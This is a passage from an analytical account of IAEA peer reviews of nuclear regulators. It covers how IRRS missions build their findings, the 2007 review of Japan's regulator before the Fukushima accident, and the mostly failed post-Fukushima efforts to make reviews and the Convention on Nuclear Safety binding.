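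The reviewers also ask the plant's senior manager about relations with the regulator, preferably without the regulator in the room. This is one of the better features of the design, since an operator may be willing to tell foreigners that inspectors seldom come or don't understand the plant. But the guidelines require only one visit to each broad category of facility, and the host's liaison officer supplies the list of sites. In China, which runs 59 reactors, a team that made only the required visits would see one plant, and the host would have had a large part in choosing it.

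At the end of each day the team meets for about an hour to compare observations and agree on possible findings. The host's liaison officer is expected to attend, which helps clear up misunderstandings quickly but also means that reviewers discuss their doubts about the regulator in front of one of its senior staff.

### How a finding is built

The team must base every finding on the IAEA safety standards, which have three levels. The fundamental principles are at the top. The safety requirements come next and use the word "shall". The safety guides are at the bottom, use "should", and describe how to meet the requirements. The main document for an IRRS mission is a set of 36 requirements on the legal and regulatory framework, of which 13 concern the government, 2 concern international cooperation, and 21 concern the regulator.

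The report sets out each finding in a table with three fields. One contains the observation, a short statement of the facts. Another cites the clause of the standards. The last contains the team's conclusion, which can take three forms:

- A recommendation is for a case where the arrangements to meet a safety requirement are missing, incomplete or badly applied. It names who must act and uses the word "should". Every shortfall against a requirement has to lead to one.
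- A suggestion points to a possible improvement where the state does not fall short of a requirement. It uses the words "should consider".
- A good practice is an arrangement clearly better than what regulators generally do elsewhere, and worth copying.

In Slovenia, the team recommended that the government "should consider" allotting enough money and staff to the country's nuclear regulators to guarantee their continued independence and performance, according to World Nuclear News' *Slovenia committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA*. This finding would naturally rest on Requirement 4, on the independence of the regulator, because the IAEA counts adequate resources as part of effective independence. The observation would have to describe the regulators' budgets and staff positions. The conclusion is addressed to the government because a regulator cannot approve its own budget.

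The news report uses the verb "recommended", but "should consider" is the wording of a suggestion. If the team followed the guidelines, it had not found that Slovenia was breaking a requirement. It may have thought the funding adequate for now but insecure. A government that receives a suggestion can truthfully tell its parliament that the team found no breach on this point, whereas a recommendation would mean that the country falls below the international standard. To keep the choice between them consistent, the guidelines assign the deputy team leader and an IAEA deputy coordinator to check that every shortfall leads to a recommendation.

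The standards still leave room for judgement. Like the Convention, they require "adequate" resources but don't specify a number of inspectors per reactor, so the reviewers have to decide what is adequate by comparison with their own countries.

### The draft, the report and the follow-up

The host receives the draft report on the second Tuesday and has until about noon the next day to comment. It may correct facts, but the recommendations and suggestions should not change at this stage, and the team has the final say on them. The host has more influence earlier in the process. The guidelines encourage reviewers to show provisional findings to their counterparts as soon as the team has agreed on them, and call for the team leader to ensure that recommendations to the government are realistically achievable. This advice is sensible if the aim is to get something done, but it could also lead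 a team to leave out a reform that the government is known to oppose.

The mission ends with an exit meeting, where the team leader presents the main findings. The IAEA then issues a press release, and there is a press conference if the host wants one. The first news tends to be favorable, and readers have to wait for the full report to learn what was wrong. For example, the team in Britain said the country was committed to strengthening its regulatory framework, and the team in Slovenia described the framework there as mature and continuously improving.

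The IAEA aims to issue the final report within two months of receiving the host's comments. For the first 90 days, only the host may release it. After that, the agency publishes it unless the host specifically asks to keep it restricted, which the host can do permanently. This is a better default than the Convention's, under which a country review report stays confidential unless the country decides to publish it. World Nuclear News noted at the time that release of Britain's 2019 report depended on ministers' agreement.

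The host then updates its action plan and alone decides whether to carry it out. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* encourages states to invite a follow-up mission within four years, and the guidelines recommend waiting at least two so that there is some progress to examine. The follow-up team, preferably with some of the original reviewers, marks each recommendation and suggestion as open, closed, or closed "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion", which lets it close a finding before the work is finished. New findings in areas covered by the first mission must rest on the standards in force during that mission, even if the IAEA has since made them stricter.

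### What a mission leaves out

An IRRS team examines a regulator's procedures and how its staff apply them. It does not re-examine a licence, recalculate a hazard or certify that a plant is safe. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), which reports on a mission less than four years before the Fukushima accident, describes an IRRS mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit".

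In a hypothetical case, an operator has designed its plant for a six-metre flood, although a flood at the site could reach ten metres. An IRRS team would ask whether national rules require a flood assessment, whether the regulator has staff able to check it, and whether the regulator makes operators repeat it when new evidence appears. If all three answers are yes, the regulator could receive a favourable report even though the six-metre figure in its files is wrong. A good team might notice that the regulator never challenges such figures, but only if it happens to look at a case where the regulator should have done so.

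The report also contains no grade. The IAEA warns against using the number of recommendations, suggestions and good practices to measure a regulator's performance or to compare countries. The warning is fair because reviews differ so much in scope and team, but it leaves a parliament or a neighbouring state with no simple way to tell a weak regulator from a strong one. The agency still maintains that a review against its standards gives a good indication of how effective a country's oversight is. That claim is more convincing for laws, staffing and procedures than for the technical quality of the regulator's decisions.

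The Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission, the IAEA's invited review of how one plant is operated, covers part of the gap. An IRRS team talks to operators to learn about their regulator, while an OSART team examines the operator itself. It can assess whether managers and staff run the plant well, and its reports include recommendations on leadership and safety culture, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). Before a plant starts up, a pre-OSART mission can review whether a new operator is ready. IRRS teams receive the reports of earlier OSART missions to the country and can question the regulator about the findings.

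The findings of an OSART mission apply to one plant, not to the regulator. The mission does not reanalyse the plant's design or the worst flood or earthquake the site could suffer. The IAEA covers those in separate services, the Technical Safety Review and the Site and External Events Design review, and a state has to invite each one. A government could therefore host an IRRS and an OSART mission and publish both reports without any foreign expert having checked the height of the plant's sea wall.

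### How many missions, and how often

The IAEA carried out more than eighty IRRS missions between 2006 and 2016, including follow-ups, according to its *IRRS Worldwide*. That is seven or eight a year. If that pace has held, the total would be about 150 by late 2026, though this is an extrapolation. Missions also go to states without nuclear power, such as Thailand in 2025, and the IAEA's mission calendar lists one to the agency itself.

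The IAEA considers a ten-year cycle ideal, with a full mission at the start and a follow-up two to four years later. This is only good practice, so no state outside the European Union is ever formally overdue. Some countries with large nuclear programmes have gone a long time without a complete review. Britain had its first full-scope mission in 2019, 13 years after the service began, although it had three narrower missions before then. China had no mission between a follow-up in 2016 and its recent one, and it now has 32 more reactors under construction. In the United States, NRC staff compared several options and recommended inviting a mission limited to the materials programme, which would exclude power reactors.

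A regulator may have good reasons for this choice, such as an earlier mission that already examined its reactor work. But the host decides, and other countries cannot insist on a review of the part that worries them most.

### Why regulators accept these limits

Most of the weaknesses arise because missions require an invitation. A government that knows its regulator is weak or under political pressure can decline to invite a mission, or exclude that regulator from the review. The IAEA responds that each state is responsible for safety on its territory, and that the missions exist to help regulators improve. A regulator that has asked for advice is also more likely to open its files and let its staff speak freely, and the IAEA considers a frank atmosphere vital to the review. Inspectors who arrived against a government's will might see less, at least without the legal powers that nuclear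 safeguards inspectors have. This is a good defence of how the missions work in countries that want them, but it doesn't address the risk to neighbours of countries that don't.

The freedom to set the scope has a similar justification. National systems differ so much that the IAEA sees no absolute measure of whether one is adequate. A modular review can be fitted to a country with two reactors or with none. Readers can at least tell from the "limited-scope" label that something is missing.

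The shortness of the visit is harder to defend on principle. The visit is short mainly because the reviewers are senior people whose own agencies have to release them from their regular work. The IAEA relies on the regulator's self-assessment to make up for the lack of time. This probably works well when the regulator is candid, since its staff put months of effort into the self-assessment, but a few days of interviews are a poor substitute for a candid self-assessment when the regulator is complacent or evasive.

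Reviewers' own agencies will also be reviewed, some of them by people from agencies the reviewers have just criticised, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient. The IAEA sees the exchange of roles as a benefit, because reviewers take ideas home and only people who have run a licensing system know where such systems tend to fail. The IAEA also screens the team for conflicts of interest. Two regulators would find it difficult to arrange a private bargain when the team comes from 17 countries, as it did for the review of China.

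Assumptions shared by reviewers and regulators are probably a greater danger than favours. After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA added to its missions a module on how regulators had responded. Its analysis of the results suggested no major implications for the regulatory regimes of the countries reviewed, according to the agency's *Strengthening Nuclear Regulatory Effectiveness in the Light of the Accident* (2013). Those regimes may have been sound, but the module concerned what regulators had done since the accident, and the reviewers belonged to the same profession as the people they were questioning.

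The IAEA dropped the module in 2018 because it had by then written the lessons of Fukushima into its safety requirements. The standards that teams used before 2011 therefore lacked some of these lessons. A recommendation must cite a requirement, so a team that noticed such a gap in a country's rules could not have recommended fixing it.

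## What reviewers found in Japan before Fukushima

In June 2007 an IRRS team spent six days examining Japan's nuclear regulator. Less than four years later, three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. The case is a good test of peer review because the team's report is public and several inquiries later identified what had been wrong with Japanese regulation at the time.

### Two safety bodies and one ministry

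The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes how Japan rebuilt its regulatory system after each scandal or accident. Construction of Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor began in 1967, when the bodies with the most influence over licensing also directed the development of nuclear power. After a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* alarmed the public, parliament created the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) in 1978 as a separate advisory body with five commissioners. In 1999 an accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers. The government responded by raising the NSC's staff from 20 to 92, and in January 2001 it set up a new regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

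NISA was attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which managed nuclear energy policy. Both belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power and whose minister signed the licences. In 2002 it emerged that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had falsified safety records. The government then set up the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) to carry out inspections and analysis for NISA. By 2007 about 350 people worked on nuclear safety at NISA, 460 at JNES and 110 at the NSC.

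Every licence application went through what the Japanese called a double check. NISA reviewed the design, the NSC reviewed NISA's work, and the minister had to consider the NSC's opinion. But the NSC also wrote the guides NISA used as its criteria, so a mistake in a guide could pass both checks. The 2007 team noted that the bodies had so far always reached consensus. It treated this as unremarkable, but it may mean that the second check added little.

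NISA had two kinds of staff. Its "policy makers" were METI recruits who moved between the ministry's departments, usually after two or three years. Its "experts" joined in mid-career, mostly from private companies, including reactor manufacturers and operators. The head of NISA changed as often as the policy makers did. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, lists six heads between January 2001 and August 2011. The head of Sweden's regulator served seven years on average, and the head of Finland's could stay until age 67.

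### The mission of June 2007

Japan requested the mission, which took place from 25 to 30 June. Two of the ten experts came from France, and one each came from Britain, Canada, China, Finland, Germany, Mexico, South Korea and the United States. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led them, and Jukka Laaksonen of Finland's STUK was his deputy. The team also included two IAEA specialists and an assistant.

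Japan limited the mission's scope to the safety of nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection. The eight modules covered law, organisation, licensing, assessment, inspection, regulations and management, but not emergency preparedness. The team measured Japan mainly against two sets of IAEA requirements, on legal and governmental infrastructure and on management systems. By then the IAEA had also published requirements on plant design (2000) and site evaluation (2003), but neither appears in the mission's list of reference material.

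At a preparatory meeting in February, Japanese officials had given presentations on accident management and on the NSC's new guide to earthquake-resistant design. The reviewers asked to hear in June how NISA got operating plants to upgrade, and mentioned both subjects as examples. But neither became one of the twelve regulatory topics for the policy discussions. Those topics included staffing, ageing equipment, transparency and internal communication.

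The team had four days to gather evidence on a country with more than 50 reactors. From Monday to Wednesday they heard and discussed presentations at NISA's headquarters. On Thursday four members visited TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, while others interviewed the NSC, JNES, the energy agency and the power companies' federation in Tokyo. They were due to give NISA a draft at 12:30 on Friday.

Eighteen days after the plant visit, an earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa harder than its designers had allowed for. The IAEA's final report, issued on 20 December, did not mention the earthquake. The omission is understandable because the report recorded what the team had seen in June, but it left out fresh evidence that a Japanese hazard estimate had been too low.

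The report contains 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions. Its summary opens with three favourable findings: Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, NISA played a major role in developing it, and work was under way to improve relations between NISA, industry and others. The team then named five priorities. The roles of NISA and the NSC should be clarified, and NISA should do more about human and organisational factors, plan its staffing, build frank relations with industry and continue to develop its management system.

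### How the accident happened

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and the reactors that were running shut down as designed. A 15-metre tsunami then disabled the instruments and all but one of the backup generators, and reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down. The surviving generator, at reactor 6, supplied reactors 5 and 6, which did not melt down. It also helped that both were already shut down for maintenance.

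Engineers call the loss of both grid power and backup generators a station blackout. Japan's design guide, revised in 1977, required plants to withstand a blackout of only about 30 minutes. According to Morimoto and Sawada, the United States adopted a stricter rule in 1988, and all American plants became able to withstand a blackout of more than four hours. Japanese authorities discussed doing the same but decided that their grid was reliable enough, and left power companies to prepare for longer blackouts voluntarily. An IAEA guide on emergency power advised regulators to consider blackouts even where supplies were highly reliable. The Japanese reasoning was weak because a reliable grid offers little protection against a single event that destroys both the power lines and the generators.

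The plant's original design assumed a tsunami about 3 metres high, and TEPCO raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 its staff made a trial calculation that gave as much as 15.7 metres. The ground beside the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO did not build defences against a tsunami of that height, and did not tell NISA about the figure until 7 March 2011. According to Morimoto and Sawada, NISA had no clear position of its own on how high a tsunami operators should expect or how they should protect a flooded site.

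The Japanese parliament's independent commission (NAIIC, 2012) found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, and gave it no specific instructions. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. TEPCO's (2012) comparison of the inquiries includes one committee's view that the company should have taken specific measures against tsunamis because natural events are so uncertain. The IAEA Director General's 2015 report put more weight on the widespread belief in Japan that its plants were too safe for such an accident to happen.

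### What the team had written about the same weaknesses

The 2007 team judged that NISA was "effectively independent" from the energy agency, as IAEA standards required. It suggested only that the law could reflect this more clearly (suggestion S1). The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion.

This judgement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The reviewers wrote that METI itself promoted nuclear energy, and NISA acted for METI's minister, so independence from one agency inside the ministry was not enough. They also described how METI officials rotated through NISA and back. Officials who expected to return to the ministry had a reason not to obstruct its policy.

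The Diet commission later called NISA's independence from politicians, the promoting ministries and the operators "a mockery". Čavoški (2013) argues in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that Japan had also breached the duty of separation in Article 8 of the Convention. She points out that the minister, not NISA, had the power to issue and revoke licences, and that NISA had asked power companies to arrange for favourable questions at government seminars on nuclear energy. The requests to the power companies became public only in July 2011, so the 2007 team could not have used them, but it did describe the minister's powers.

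The team did worry about NISA's relations with industry. It had the impression that NISA directed and overruled the operators instead of listening to them, and it suggested building mutual understanding and trust. Four years later the Diet commission found collusion, which is nearly the opposite problem. Both findings may be correct, because a regulator can be overbearing about the details of equipment and still give way on expensive questions such as flood protection. A visiting team is much more likely to notice how officials talk to operators than what those officials fail to require.

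The team was more direct about the division of work between the two safety bodies. In Recommendation R1, it called for the roles of NISA and the NSC to be clarified, especially in producing safety guides, and it separately recommended that NISA take the main responsibility for the guides. The Director General's 2015 report confirmed the problem, finding that several organisations had shared the work in complicated ways and that it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions on a safety issue without delay.

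The team was also right about inspection. The law allowed NISA's inspectors to inspect plants only at set times, and outside those times they sometimes relied on what the report calls a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The reviewers recommended allowing access at any time and clarifying NISA's authority to shut down a badly run plant, since the legal basis for a shutdown was clear only when equipment was faulty. The 2015 report criticised the inspection programme as too rigid.

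The reviewers were much gentler about severe accidents. They recorded that Japan had no legal rules on accidents beyond the design basis, because it considered its plants safe enough already. NISA had urged operators to prepare for such accidents and to carry out probabilistic safety assessments, but both were voluntary. In suggestion S8, the team wrote that NISA "should continue to develop" a systematic approach to these accidents. The wording implied that NISA was on the right track, and the suggestion set no date for a rule. The 2015 report listed severe accident management among the areas where Japanese regulation had fallen short of international practice. Even after the Fukushima accident, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Japan's stress tests*, an IAEA team was still advising NISA to require comprehensive accident management programmes "eventually".

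Japanese operators had to carry out a periodic safety review at least every ten years, but they did not have to submit the results to NISA as a separate document. NISA's inspectors checked the various parts in rotation. Japanese licences had no expiry date, so no renewal required anyone to judge the plant as a whole. The reviewers suggested that operators send NISA a single summary report with all the conclusions. The 2015 report also listed periodic safety reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards among the areas where Japan had not fully followed international practice.

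The team also noticed that events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan, and that the Japanese found it hard to see their relevance until something similar happened at home. One of the team's examples was the clogging of filters that protect emergency cooling pumps. This had happened at Barsebäck in Sweden in July 1992, when steam from a valve tore off insulation and the debris partly blocked a filter. The reviewers recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make operators learn from other plants, including foreign ones. They did not apply the point to NISA's own rules on blackouts, although one reviewer worked for the American regulator, which had had a stricter rule for 19 years.

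The reviewers wrote that NISA had no arrangements for resolving internal disputes and no formal system through which its staff could raise concerns, but they did not recommend or suggest creating either. Morimoto and Sawada consider the lack of a formal process for dissenting expert opinions one of three root causes of the accident, because some experts had reportedly objected to the tsunami assumptions. They argue that NISA might have revised those assumptions promptly if it had had such a process. The other two root causes they identify are slow action on new regulatory issues and the lack of any regular review of existing guides.

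### Japan at the review meetings

Japan had submitted a national report for each of the first four review meetings under the Convention. Its fifth, the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (September 2010), states that the country "has been steadily implementing the obligations". NISA prepared the report with help from the energy agency and the Federation of Electric Power Companies, among others, so promoters and operators of nuclear power contributed to the official account of their regulator's independence.

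The report's list of main progress since 2007 includes a new inspection system, an email service for emergency information, guidelines on human error and a favourable assessment of a reactor that had reached 40 years of operation. About one of the report's more than 180 pages covers the re-evaluation of hazards at existing sites.

There is little evidence of how other countries judged these reports, because country group discussions are confidential. Japan's national reports had openly described NISA as part of METI since 2001, so other governments had ten years to object. If any did, it had no visible effect, since NISA was still part of METI when the tsunami struck. Čavoški notes that at the third review meeting, in 2005, governments expressed serious concern about the independence and capabilities of regulators in general.

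The parties could discuss a particular regulator's independence when a political dispute had already made it public. At the 2008 meeting, Seong-Ho Na, a South Korean member of the 2007 team, chaired a country group that included Canada. He recalls in 나 (2008), *원자력안전협약회의와 6위국가의 역할*, that Canada's parliament had restarted a research reactor that the regulator had stopped on safety grounds, and that the regulator's head had lost her job. Whether this breached the Convention became an international issue. No such dispute drew attention to Japan's regulator, NISA, whose head did not stop reactors against the ministry's wishes.

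The fifth review meeting opened on 4 April 2011, 24 days after the tsunami. By then three of the reactors that Japan's report covered had melted down. The parties reaffirmed their commitment to the Convention's aims and began to discuss what had gone wrong.

### Unseen, understated or ignored

The 2007 review did so little good because the reviewers missed some weaknesses and described others too mildly, and the Japanese ignored what they wrote about still others.

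The reviewers' report does not mention tsunamis or station blackout, the two problems that led most directly to the meltdowns. The reviewers could hardly have calculated a wave height in six days, and their reference standards did not cover sites or emergency power. But NISA had known of the flooding risk at Fukushima Daiichi since the previous year, and at least one reviewer came from a country with a strict blackout rule. Together, NISA and the reviewers probably knew enough to start a useful discussion, but neither the self-assessment nor the agenda prompted one.

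The reviewers saw the lack of severe accident rules and understated it. They did the same with the periodic safety reviews and, above all, with NISA's place inside METI. They may have held back out of politeness, but the wording of the standards is another possible explanation. The two clauses they cited for their suggestion on severe accidents are about demonstrating safety in general, and neither mentions accidents beyond the design basis, so they may not have supported anything stronger than a suggestion. That explanation does not apply to independence, because the standard was explicit and the reviewers' own report contained the facts that counted against NISA.

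The advice Japan ignored was mainly about how to reorganise its regulatory system. Čavoški writes that the government did not act on the 2007 recommendations at the time, citing the government's own *National Report of Japan for the Second Extraordinary Meeting* (2012). This is slightly too sweeping, since NISA issued the guidelines on human error in 2008 and introduced the new inspection system in 2009, though it had been working on both before the team arrived. The harder changes would have taken powers away from existing bodies. NISA remained in METI, and the NSC continued its double checks, until a new regulator replaced NISA and the NSC in September 2012.

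No follow-up mission examined what NISA had done. Morimoto and Sawada noted in October 2011 that Japan had not yet applied for one. The next mission, described in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), reviewed the new regulator.

The rapid turnover at NISA is only a partial excuse. Kenkichi Hirose, who headed the agency during the mission, left in July 2007, weeks after the exit meeting. But his two successors, Yasuhisa Komoda and Nobuaki Terasaka, were on the list of Japanese officials for the preparatory mission that February, and Terasaka was in charge when the tsunami struck. NISA's leaders therefore had good reason to know what the reviewers had said, but nobody outside Japan could require them to act on it.

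### A fair judgement of the mission

In the reviewers' defence, Japan had set the scope, and the mission was never meant to certify plants. Within that scope, the team identified much of what the inquiries later criticised: confused responsibilities, restricted inspections, weak periodic reviews, voluntary severe accident measures and a reluctance to learn from abroad. A member of the Diet who read the whole report in early 2008 could have used it to question the minister. The 2007 team also had less to cite, because the IAEA's detailed standards on severe accident management were still recent when its experts returned after the accident.

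This defence is weaker for the summary than for the body of the report. Most politicians and journalists would have read only the first few pages, which described Japan's framework as comprehensive and still improving. The lack of rules on severe accidents was not among the five priorities. Japan could also cite the favourable parts as evidence of good regulation, including the recognition, as a good practice, of its efforts to improve the law after incidents. These parts left readers with a better opinion of the system than the details justified, although they were not false.

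### Could a stricter review have changed the defences?

A stricter review in 2007 could have saved the plant only if someone had questioned the tsunami estimate and persuaded NISA that it was too low. NISA would then have had to order improvements, and TEPCO would have had to finish them by March 2011, less than four years after the review.

The first step was outside the mission's scope, and a broader scope would not have been enough, because IRRS teams do not recalculate hazards. In June 2007 TEPCO's official estimate of tsunami height was 5.7 metres, and TEPCO did not calculate the height of 15.7 metres until a year later. A separate IAEA review of the site might have challenged the official estimate if Japan had invited one.

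A stricter IRRS team could instead have asked for deadlines. In September 2006 NISA told operators to check their existing plants against the NSC's new earthquake guide, which also covered tsunamis, but TEPCO had still not finished the check at Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami came. Recommending a fixed date for finishing such checks would have been within the scope of a regulatory review, and it might have brought the higher figure to NISA years earlier. NISA would still have had to act on that figure, and its response to the flooding risk it already knew about gives little reason to think it would have. Morimoto and Sawada think it is unclear whether even a firm NISA policy on tsunamis would have led operators to expect one this large and put effective measures in place.

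A more searching review might resemble the one Sweden held after the filter blockage at Barsebäck. The head of the Swedish regulator asked the government for an outside review of his agency because its safety review of the plant had failed to consider such an event. The team included former executives of the American regulator and specialists in aircraft safety. A known mistake gives reviewers something definite to trace back through the organisation. Even so, when the team reported in the mid-1990s, its main criticism was that many of the agency's procedures were undocumented. It is far from certain that a similar team in Tokyo would have found the problem with the sea wall.

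Rules on blackouts and severe accidents offered a better chance, because they didn't depend on predicting the height of a tsunami. In 2007 the reviewers could have firmly recommended that NISA make every operator plan for the loss of all power, whatever the cause. Portable generators, spare batteries and watertight doors take much less time to install than a sea wall. The generator that survived at reactor 6 shows how much a single working power source could matter. Requiring plants to withstand a blackout for only a few hours, as in the United States, would not have been enough by itself, since the power was out for days and the flood also ruined batteries and switchgear. Morimoto and Sawada accept that a formal requirement for longer blackouts might not have prevented the accident, but believe it would have made the operators' response more reliable.

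A stricter report would therefore probably not have prevented the flooding. It would have had a somewhat better chance of reducing the damage, but only if NISA had made the recommendation binding within a year or two. NISA had not acted that quickly on the recommendations it did receive.

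## Attempts to make the treaty stricter after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident gave governments that wanted binding reviews their best chance since Chernobyl. In 2011 they tried to strengthen the IAEA's reviews, and from 2012 to 2015 they tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Both attempts ended in non-binding commitments.

### Reviews of randomly chosen plants

Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, opened a conference of ministers in Vienna on 20 June 2011 with five proposals. In his speech, published by the IAEA, he called for stronger safety standards that every state would apply, regular reviews of all plants, more effective regulators, better preparation for emergencies, and a larger role for the agency in analysing an accident as it happened.

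The proposal on reviews was the boldest. Each country would first assess its own plants' safety margins against earthquakes, tsunamis and floods, within 12 to 18 months. IAEA teams would then review plant operation, emergency preparedness and the regulator's effectiveness. The agency could not visit all the world's 440 reactors in a few years, so Amano suggested reviewing one in ten plants, chosen at random, over about three years. States would consent in advance to a review of any of their plants, so the proposal required no treaty amendment. Every IAEA member would receive the reports, and follow-up missions would check whether the host had acted on them.

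Random selection would have ended the host country's freedom to choose which plant foreign reviewers saw, or to invite none. Amano argued that operators would take more care if any plant could be selected. The incentive would have been modest, since at the proposed rate a plant could expect a review once in 30 years and would have a 73% chance of going nine years without one. Even if Fukushima Daiichi had been selected in 2008, the team might still have accepted TEPCO's official tsunami estimate. The national assessments were better suited to that problem, but each country would have carried out its own.

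According to the IAEA (2011) report on the conference, the five proposals had broad support, and many delegates wanted them to form the core of an action plan. Support was weaker than this suggests. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, Amano told reporters that European countries, Japan and the United States had accepted international peer review, and contrasted them with emerging and developing economies. France and Britain backed Amano, but CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests* quotes the French ecology minister, Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, as saying that some countries were wary of giving the IAEA more power "for reasons of sovereignty".

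Accepting peer review did not mean accepting an obligation to undergo it. Hibbs (2015) writes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that Russia and Switzerland proposed soon after the accident to make IAEA reviews and standards compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected such ideas as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

### How the Action Plan became voluntary

The IAEA's staff spent the summer turning the proposals into an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, and they weakened the demands on states with each draft. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compares the third draft, dated 29 August, with the earlier ones. The IAEA had already dropped random selection and the target of reviewing 10% of reactors in three years. Countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" in the second draft, but were "strongly encouraged to voluntarily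 host" them in the third. The IAEA also added the word "voluntarily" to a clause under which each country with nuclear power would host at least one OSART mission to a plant within three years, and it deleted a sentence that called the plan a significant step forward.

Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the states stressing the primary role of national authorities. Less than six months after the accident, one Western diplomat thought governments were becoming less willing to act together as memories of Fukushima faded.

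The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors adopted the plan by consensus on 13 September. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) reports that Canada called it "a timid response" that added few commitments and little transparency or peer review. Germany had wanted clearer and stricter commitments, and Australia, Singapore and New Zealand were also unhappy. A diplomat at the meeting named Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the chief opponents of giving the agency more authority. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's earlier proposal for compulsory reviews, unless Moscow changed its mind or objected to the particular powers in the drafts. The United States was content with the removal of the stronger language because it believed that domestic regulators should have full control of nuclear safety.

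All 151 IAEA members endorsed the plan later that month. It lists twelve main actions, from safety assessments to research. Burns describes it as a statement of political commitment rather than a binding agreement. Amano had wanted every member to see the review reports, but the text released by the IAEA lets the agency publish the results only "with the consent of the State concerned".

Early evidence went against one possible argument for the voluntary wording, that states would invite more reviews after such an accident without being forced to. Dalton (2013), in *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*, reported that Amano told plant operators in May 2013 that requests for OSART missions "do not appear to have increased" since Fukushima, and that several countries had still never made one. Some states did respond. The UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report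 Aug 2013* (2013) lists an IRRS mission to Britain that September and a full-scope one planned for 2019, which took place on schedule. But Britain had supported stronger reviews from the start, so its example shows little about how encouragement affects reluctant governments.

### The extraordinary meeting of 2012

In April 2011, weeks after the accident, the parties to the Convention agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting on its lessons, which took place in August 2012. Switzerland proposed amendments to the treaty, two of which Burns describes. One would have required every party to let outside experts review its regulator, and the other would have removed the provisions that allow states to keep their reports and debates confidential.

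Neither proposal became law. Instead of adopting the proposed duty to host a review, the parties agreed that the next national reports should describe what each country was doing to protect its regulator from undue influence, "including, where appropriate, information on the hosting of IRRS missions". This still had some value, because a country that had never invited a mission would have to admit it or leave an obvious gap in its report.

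The parties also revised the three documents that govern the review process. This was the easiest kind of reform because no parliament has to ratify a change to guidelines. National reports became public after the 2017 meeting, which gave Switzerland part of the openness it had wanted without an amendment.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty needed amending. Čavoški argued in 2013 that its monitoring had proved ineffective and that both the monitoring and the safety rules should be stricter. Burns, who had just retired as general counsel of the NRC, thought the accident had exposed a lack of vigilance in applying the treaty's principles rather than a gap in them. He was largely right about the independence of regulators, because Article 8 already covered it and a second article repeating it would have changed nothing unless somebody enforced it. His argument is weaker on plant design,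 because the treaty did not specify what a plant should be able to prevent if its core melted.

### What Switzerland wanted to add to Article 18

Switzerland's next proposal addressed that gap. The IAEA, which administers the treaty, sent it to the parties on 19 December 2013. It would have added a paragraph to Article 18, which covers design and construction. The IAEA summary of the later conference gives the two-sentence text. The first sentence would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to mitigate its effects and avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". Under the second, which caused the trouble, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" in order to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

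This was not very controversial for new reactors, because designers were already working towards it. In a severe accident, the molten core can melt through the steel vessel that holds it and attack the concrete below. Hibbs explains that the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a core catcher outside the vessel to contain the molten core, while the American AP1000 is meant to keep it inside the vessel.

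Under the proposed amendment, the operator of a 1970s reactor would have had to show what would happen to the surrounding land if the core melted, and then find ways to keep the radioactive material in. Such an operator cannot easily put a core catcher under the reactor. Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Switzerland originally wanted to require back-up systems that would contain contamination in an accident. The text set no numerical limit and called only for "appropriate" improvements, so it is unclear how much an old plant would have had to install, or whether it would have had to match new ones. Hibbs notes that the parties would have had to settle the specific requirements after adopting the amendment.

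The Swiss approach had an advantage over rules based on hazard estimates. An objective about contamination makes the operator plan for a melted core whatever the cause, so it depends less on correctly predicting the height of a tsunami.

At the sixth review meeting, in March and April 2014, Switzerland failed to persuade all the parties to support its proposed amendment, but two-thirds of those voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on it within a year. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, announced this as a success in *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), though some of the states that voted for the conference may not have been ready to adopt the amendment.

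### The case against the amendment

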